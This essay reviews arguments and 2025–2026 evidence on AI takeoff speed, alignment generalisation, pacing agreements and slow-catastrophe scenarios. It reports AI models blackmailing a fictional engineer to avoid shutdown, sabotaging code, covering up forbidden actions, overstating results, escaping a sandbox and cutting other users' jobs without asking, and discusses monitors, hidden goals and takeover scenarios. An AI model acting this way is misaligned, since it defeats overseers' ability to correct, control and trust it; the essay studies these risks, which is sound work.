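rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied to improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it

In *AI 2027*, improving AI is difficult and gets harder, but AIs that do research increase the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once someone has found the right design. Progress would then be rapid even if the effort stayed the same, so his argument does not depend on AIs improving themselves.

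In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) Byrnes argues that the new design would be much harder to align than a language model, because it would not learn by imitation. He thinks language models get nearly all their competence from predicting human text. In an example with partly invented numbers, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof starts at 10<sup>−50</sup>. Training on human text raises it to 0.1 per cent, human feedback to 1 per cent, and practice on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Human text therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 powers of ten in the improvement. In his view, the model also picks up human habits from that text, and people who act kindly are usually not hiding a plan to betray someone.

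A brain-like AI would get its goals from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it rewards. Byrnes imagines it watching a man queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it doesn't come to want to queue, to fit in or to see the man happy. If its developers reward it for seeming kind, it would earn the same rewards whether it learned "don't do bad things" or "don't get caught", and he expects it to learn the second. It would also keep learning after its release, so even if its goals were good at the start, they might not last.

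Both conclusions depend on the new design, but on different features of it. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, and bad goals because the AI would not pick up human habits by imitation. A new design could therefore arrive suddenly and still be safe if someone had worked out how to reward real kindness. Byrnes is trying to work this out himself, and he believes the human genome produces compassion with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he expects developers to choose an AI's basic drives directly, and partly because he thinks a superintelligence could care about more than the final outcome of its actions.

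The risk of misalignment could also grow in language models without a jump in their abilities. Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that hides a plan, and everything else. Training on human feedback removes much of the third kind, but the people giving the feedback can't tell the first two apart. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards success by any means, which he thinks favours the second kind. If companies rely increasingly on this training, models could gradually lose the human habits that made them fairly safe.

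In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, but he acknowledged he could be wrong. If they do become superintelligent, his argument for a sudden takeoff loses its main premise. His worry about alignment would remain, because he thinks they could become so only with much more practice of this kind and much less influence from human writing.

### Which training carries over?

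Experiments on existing models can show how far alignment training extends beyond the situations it covers. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's blackmail mostly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the test, Claude was an agent that could read and send emails, and its good behaviour in conversation did not carry over to that role. This resembles the sharp left turn on a small scale, but companies do train their models to work as agents, while the AI Soares describes gains abilities that nobody trained.

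Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 per cent |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15 per cent |
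| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3 per cent |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1 per cent |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1 per cent |

The conversations in the last row least resemble the tests, because the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. The researchers had Claude revise each answer in these conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Without that revision, the model still misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests. The good results therefore depended on careful answers as well as on the kind of situation.

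In a broader automated audit, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The same thing happened with models Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet almost never blackmailed anyone, and the two models looked about equally safe on the blackmail tests, but Sonnet misbehaved far more often than Opus in unfamiliar situations.

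In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used exercises meant to make the model less harmful, so the result does not show that the benefits would survive training that makes a model much more capable.

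Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether good behaviour determines what a model values. They trained two models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same standard alignment training. The models ended up with different values. This supports Soares's point that the same good behaviour is compatible with different goals. It also suggests that training on such documents first could be a remedy, since they influenced which values the models adopted.

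Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found four more kinds of failure in experiments with leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These results are compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalise much better than others. Developers can improve how well alignment generalises, but they can't yet rely on it to do so.

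### From small steps to a large one

Most of these experiments change the situation and keep the model's abilities about the same, whereas Soares's claim is about what happens when those abilities grow. Kutasov and colleagues used their methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. A closer test of Soares's claim would give the same alignment training to a series of increasingly capable models, then test them all in situations new to every one of them. Researchers could also align one model, make it much more capable without further alignment training, and test it again.

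Soares said in advance that an AI's success with moral questions would be little evidence either way, because he expects AIs to do better on such measures before the turn. He admitted that people who doubt him may therefore go on doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a turn, but he could not say which levels. Byrnes similarly holds that studying models from before the turn can't settle what will happen after it.

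This means that most encouraging experimental results wouldn't count against their claim, which should limit anyone's confidence in it. The experiments still bear on parts of the argument. Claude 4's blackmail is evidence that good behaviour in one setting doesn't automatically extend to another, though the success of the advice training suggests that it sometimes does. If the same methods kept working through several large gains in ability, the turn would have to come from something those gains had not included, such as Byrnes's self-directed learning.

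Such tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Researchers who read only a model's words have less evidence about why a more capable model behaves well, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity.

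## How fast could AI improve, and can the pace be chosen?

The time researchers have to inspect a model depends on how soon a more capable one replaces it, and forecasts of how soon that will happen differ widely. In 2021 the main dispute was between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano had taken up Hanson's case for gradual growth, but he expected the growth to come from machine learning rather than emulated brains.

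### How fast is a "slow" takeoff?

In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that output now doubles about every 25 years. A takeoff that barely counts as slow would therefore make the economy grow about six times as fast as it does today, and then faster still.

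History mostly fits the pattern Christiano expects. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this measure the Industrial Revolution was gradual. But estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, and history has had only a few great changes in growth, so two exceptions matter.

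*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how quickly a slow takeoff could go. Suppose that AI can do any work people can, that people produce 100 units a year, and that AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output matches people's, it is about 1 unit, for a total of 101. When it catches up, the total is 200, and a year later it is 400, the first one-year doubling. Total output had nearly doubled over the previous four years, and would have fully doubled if people's output had grown slightly. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, yet AI's share of the economy rises from 1 to 75 per cent in five years.

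Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, once made a similar forecast from a detailed model. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compared this pace to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

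### The 2021 argument over smooth trends

Christiano argued that before anyone can build an impressive machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still valuable. Chess programs, ships and computers all improved steadily. He did not consider this conclusive, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on the measure people care about. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced hardly any power. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything.

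Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give any warning. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. Regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy, and he thought AI could destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. A misaligned AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. In that case, its bad goals would make a gradual takeoff look sudden, so smooth economic growth is less reassuring if AIs may be hiding some of their abilities.

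Yudkowsky and Christiano debated at length what chimpanzees suggest about AI. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, a small fraction of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in the same fraction of its history since 1955, it would take about one year. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. Alexander compared this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. AI companies are always looking for such easy gains, so they are less likely to miss a large one. Yudkowsky thought the case still showed that a small change in design can make a mind far more general. Alexander ended up giving the analogy little weight. Christiano does seem to have the stronger argument,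 because Yudkowsky's reply shows that such a change is possible but not that AI companies would find it suddenly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that AI would eventually speed up its own development. Yudkowsky imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people and could repeat all the thinking between Socrates and Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He saw no reason for such minds to need the usual eighteen months to design better chips. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it, so progress would follow a gradual curve like the one Martin drew.

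### A simple growth model

Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a fixed number of chips. Once AI does the research, a rise in *S* also raises the research effort. The growth rate of *S* is then

(1/*S*) × d*S*/d*t* = *kS*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>

Here *k* is a constant and *a* is the return to research effort. If *a* is 1, twice the effort produces twice the speed. The other exponent, *b*, measures how much harder each gain becomes as the easier discoveries run out. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows:

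| *a* | *b* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years |

In the top row, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. Their total approaches a limit of about 41 months, at which point *S* becomes infinite. As with Yudkowsky's 2008 equation, this can't happen, so something the model leaves out must slow growth before then. The bottom row has the same feedback loop, but research gets harder faster than the AI gets better at it.

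Growth in this model is smooth, but the steps between releases can still be large. Suppose testing takes three months, so a company releases a model every three months. In the top row, the first release is 16 per cent better than the starting point, but the release at month 39 is more than six times as good as the one at month 36. A takeoff can therefore be gradual for the AIs building each version but become discontinuous for the people testing it, because the tests do not get any faster.

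### What are the returns to research?

Economists often combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = *a*/*b*, and an intelligence explosion requires *r* to be greater than 1. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way of estimating it:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

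Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses an estimate that it improves threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. The inputs to this progress are harder to measure because they include both people and chips. Suppose they have grown 4.5-fold a year, which is the first paper's figure for the computation in leading training runs. Then *r* is ln 3/ln 4.5, or 0.73, on the lower estimate of efficiency gains and ln 6/ln 4.5, or 1.19, on the higher one. Growth is predicted to fizzle out at the lower value of *r* and explode at the higher one, so existing public estimates can't settle which will happen.

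Davidson discusses one reason such estimates may be too high. Some new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method saves only about a tenth of the computation when researchers discover it, but makes training four times as efficient once runs are a thousand times larger. Companies have been enlarging their runs every year, so they credit the method with the larger gain. During an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would barely change, so most of that gain would not occur.

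Davidson suggests testing the new methods at last year's scale, and he wants the companies to publish the results. In his made-up example, this lowers the estimate of one year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. He guesses that the real correction is small because companies probably measure progress every few months. But a correction as large as the one in his example would cut *r* by about a quarter, enough to take it from 1.19 to below 1.

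Scarce chips also limit growth more directly, because researchers need them to run experiments. Suppose doubling AI labour on the same chips raises research output by 46 per cent instead of 100 per cent, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.55. With *b* still at 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes 8.6 years instead of 3.3. Better software partly makes up for this, since it also allows more experiments on the same chips, but it helps less when an experiment takes a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development. AI research falls in between, because an AI can write code in minutes but may have to wait weeks to see how a large model turns out.

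MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI's share is large, total effort will grow at roughly AI's rate. This forecast extrapolates growth in both chips and software, so it could come true even if *r* is below 1.

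### AI 2027 and the measurements so far

The best-known attempt to put dates on this is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to help build the next. This makes its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026 and about fifty times faster by the autumn of 2027. Its staff then find signs that their newest AI is misaligned, and a small committee must decide whether to stop using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, builds an AI whose reasoning its staff can read, and keeps control.

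Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that reality was somewhat ahead of this scenario in late 2026. He was commenting on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed study of the question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

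The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

The cause is also in dispute. In comments on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving 90 per cent faster in April of that year, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. Nostalgebraist suspects that the same change in training, made later, caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. If so, each company's progress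 sped up once, with no feedback loop.

Mowshowitz stresses that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clearer, and METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Neither point rules out nostalgebraist's explanation, which is about how Anthropic used its computing power. The pace over the next year or two should help show which explanation is right. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, but if the cause was a single change in training, it should rise once and then hold steady. Even if METR is right about the cause, we can't infer from a doubling of speed whether *r* is above 1, because AI could double the pace of research once and still run into steeply diminishing returns.

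AI has done less well in tests of original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The team, part of a Princeton project called CRUX, had recorded its predictions before the runs (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026).

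Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol also carried out the later stages of training for Luna, another OpenAI model, after a fairly vague instruction. These results are compatible, because an AI that does most of the engineering can save researchers a lot of time even if its own ideas are poor. But as long as people have to supply the ideas, research effort will rise more slowly than the AI's engineering ability, and the simple model above will overestimate growth.

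Some forecasters expect this stage to be short. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that judging which ideas are worth pursuing will be automated as steadily as engineering has been, and the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

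### Can companies choose the pace?

The speed of takeoff depends partly on people, who decide how many chips to use for research and when to stop a training run, although growth models can make it look fixed by nature. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions that incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

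The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that training of the most advanced models now takes place without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

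These pauses are evidence that stopping is possible despite competition. But they lasted about two weeks at most, and OpenAI gave up little. If AI software doubles in a year, an eleven-day pause delays progress by 3 per cent of a doubling. In the explosive case in the table, the eleventh doubling takes eleven days. A pause of that length would then give safety researchers much more time relative to the pace of progress, but a company that paused could lose its lead over its rivals.

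Both pauses also began with something people could see. An AI that hid its goals and stayed in its sandbox would give its developers no such reason to stop. Whether the pace can be chosen therefore depends partly on alignment research, because no one will slow down over misalignment that no one has noticed.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tying the pace to that research. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based mainly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. If the companies kept to this, AI could not advance far beyond their ability to control it, however large *r* was.

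Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could respect the limit while using reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable. Such a limit would also push developers towards the kind of training that Byrnes thinks makes bad goals more likely.

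A limit on the size of training runs would work no better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than bigger runs have. But he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests limiting the chips that companies use for all their research.

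In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, propose a way to slow AI progress. Companies would log everything their chips do, sort the work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and publish the share of computing power that goes to each, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. It could keep earning money during the slowdown, which makes the plan easier to accept than a complete stop.

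Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their scheme would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could bring the error down to about 6 per cent. They also find it hard to say exactly which research makes AI more capable. Better algorithms would also weaken the scheme by letting the same chips do more research. If efficiency kept improving three- to sixfold a year, a company could return to its old level of research in 8 to 13 months without using more chips. The slowdown would delay some of those improvements, but the permitted share might still have to keep falling.

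Any agreement of this kind also needs people to recognise when they have reached a limit. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but did not publish this judgement until November. A four-month delay is tolerable if AI takes a year to double in ability, but in the explosive case AI becomes about nine times as capable in the four months before month 39.

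## Can either problem cause a catastrophe without the other?

Even if AI companies kept an agreement to slow down, the extra time would protect people only from dangers they could notice and fix. One way to find out how much speed and alignment each matter is to look for scenarios in which things still go badly wrong despite a slow takeoff or despite aligned AI. Writers on AI risk have described both kinds, and some in which takeoff is slow and every AI does what its user wants.

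### Misaligned AI in a slow takeoff

The best-known account of a slow catastrophe is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano doubted the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He wrote that a fast takeoff would make the problems worse, "but I'm scared even if we have several years." He assumed that companies would use AI throughout the economy even though nobody had solved intent alignment.

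In the first part of his story, AI becomes extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure quickly. It can learn by trial and error how to persuade a man to vote for a candidate, but not whether that vote would help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that soon enough. People therefore give AIs measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for a company or fewer reported crimes for a police force. These work for a while and then stop matching what people wanted.

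Suppose, for example, that ten hours of police work can either prevent ten crimes or keep five out of the statistics by discouraging complaints. A force rewarded for low reported crime will spend its time preventing crime. If AI then lets the police hide twenty crimes in those ten hours but prevent no more than before, the same reward favours hiding them. The goal was slightly wrong all along, but it did little harm until cheating became the easier way to achieve it. This would happen however slowly the AI improved.

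Christiano expects people to fix the early cases with better measures and extra rules. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix, and they have to leave that work to AIs that are also pursuing something measurable. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while, and the forces taking control away from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries may try to stop, but they fall behind the others economically and militarily.

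The second part is about AIs that want influence for themselves. Such an AI would do well in training, because an AI that does its job well is likely to be given more to do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce one. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect many of them. But training changes a model in small steps, so a model might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

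If these AIs become common, they behave well as long as people could still recover if they all failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Either way, the catastrophe can come suddenly even after a slow takeoff. People might have promptly corrected every small failure and never seen a medium-sized one that would have warned them.

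Some readers thought Christiano was predicting a peaceful slide into irrelevance. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that by then any effective army would consist of robots, so AIs could take what they wanted by force. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggested other ways things could go wrong, including companies whose AIs merge until one of them controls a country's whole economy. Christiano replied that he had deliberately described something close to business as usual. He wanted people to separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as a fast takeoff.

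His story does separate the two problems. Someone who thinks foom is impossible still has to explain why people would solve intent alignment in time, or why they would refuse to deploy AIs without it. But the story shows only that a slow catastrophe is possible, and such a catastrophe depends on people failing for years to fix a problem that many can partly see.

### Aligned AI in a slow takeoff

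Christiano's scenario requires AIs with the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI follows its instructions. The paper focuses on economies, cultures and states.

These institutions serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the institutions can't work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. People can buy coffee because many others want to earn a living by growing, shipping and making it, and they can afford it because someone pays them for their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much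 damage it can do to them.

If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, the institutions no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, with an automated police force, would have even less reason to listen. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. This is much like the gradual transfer of jobs and wealth that one of Harms's commenters thought people could manage by correcting mistakes along the way.

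Using one institution to correct another may not help. If AI takes everyone's job and the government pays people an income from taxes on AI, they will depend on the state for money, but the state will no longer depend on them for taxes. At best, they might remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy is for. At worst, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

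Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people who lose their wages can still own companies and land, and that AIs could invest for them. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and governments can tax whatever AIs do earn. He also can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if truthful AIs warned them it was about to happen. Only a few dozen people would need to agree to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

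Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that *everybody* would lose power. But he accepts that competition could leave only a small elite with power, even if nobody set out to seize it. That would also be a catastrophe for most people, and it could happen without a fast takeoff or a disobedient AI.

Davidson thinks that people could deal with the problems as they appeared, with help from AI. But when he tried to build the strongest version of the scenario, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. They sell AIs that flatter customers and play down long-term dangers, because customers prefer them. People who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. These AIs are mildly misaligned but do not seek power, which puts the scenario somewhere between Christiano's and that of Kulveit and colleagues.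 Davidson doubts that AI would stay this way for long, since millions of AIs would be working on alignment.

Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows them down. Society slides towards disaster with little resistance. He expects people to organise against AI, and others to organise against them. Beliefs can also have large effects before the facts justify them, as when customers ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of approaching superintelligence might likewise cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a smooth slide is unlikely, but the upheaval might itself do great harm.

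Much therefore depends on whether loyal AIs would help people cooperate. One member of Kulveit's team was unsure, and imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding threats, or turn down a complicated deal for fear it would weaken their side later.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

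Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether AI agents that serve different people cooperate well. They used five leading models and 77 scenarios in which people had to share something scarce. In some runs, a single agent served everybody. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The users had different goals, but there was room for sensible compromises. Claude Opus 5 got these results in three of the four settings:

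| What people shared | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI use, among 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64 per cent | 30 per cent |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline, among 4 programmers | Value of code added, compared with the best possible | 92 per cent | 81 per cent |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84 per cent | 71 per cent |

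In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking in which one user had a special request. The single agent granted the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, another agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but when that agent placed it, it could see the message in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

Larger teams also left more of the work undone. When the number of researchers rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did so.

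These failures only partly resemble the ones Kulveit and colleagues fear, because an agent that does nothing lets down its own user as well as the group. The experiment shows that a model that can do a job alone may do it badly among other people's agents, but it does not show that loyal and competent agents would ruin a society. Simple remedies also worked. A lead agent helped research teams of every size, and clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95 per cent, well above the single agent. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that real shared workspaces may have no leader or common instructions, and the same is true of rival companies and states.

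### Aligned AI in a fast takeoff

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that everything depends on alignment and list challenges that would remain even if AI never tried to take over. Whoever controls superintelligence could seize power. Rapid research could produce new biological weapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has thought of yet. People would also have to decide what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space, while AI was changing how people find out what is true.

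"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why speed matters with a thought experiment in which everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

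Human thought and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, the acceleration would change nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Aligned AIs could give good advice, but some challenges may arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to ask. Some solutions also have to come early. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win the race, but the winner will have less reason to agree afterwards.

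Speed matters more for some of these dangers than for others. New weapons are more dangerous if they arrive faster than defences and treaties. But a small group with an obedient robot army could keep everyone else out of power whether takeoff had lasted a month or thirty years, although a fast takeoff might make it easier to get that far ahead. Whether the robots would obey an order to help with a coup matters more than speed. In every case, the damage comes from something besides speed, such as a weapon or a would-be dictator, and a fast takeoff with aligned AI is dangerous because it gives people less time to deal with these threats.

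### Successors with different values

Even AIs with good values might have successors without them. One essay on the forum LessWrong grants almost every hopeful assumption about a slow takeoff, including that the first AIs are roughly aligned, that defences mostly keep up with weapons, and that an agreement protects the Earth. The writer still guesses that within 10 to 80 years most ordinary humans would be dead or would have had to become something else to keep up.

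Natural selection will favour AIs that acquire resources aggressively and build successors that do the same. Suppose that these AIs start with 1 per cent of all resources and increase their holdings by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grow by 5 per cent. They will own half of everything after about 99 years, or after about one year in a world that runs a hundred times as fast. A slower takeoff delays this result but doesn't prevent it.

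The writer thinks that stopping this permanently would take something powerful enough to restrain every greedy AI and wise enough not to stifle everything else. One critic replied that nobody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a safe route to the present, and that any drastic attempt would probably have made things worse. This is a good argument against detailed plans, but the critic admitted that muddling through might not end well either.

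The essay borrows much of its reasoning from Hanson, who is far less upset by the conclusion. He thinks every generation gives way to successors with different values, and AIs would simply be the next. In his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he calls AIs "literally our descendants" and says fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

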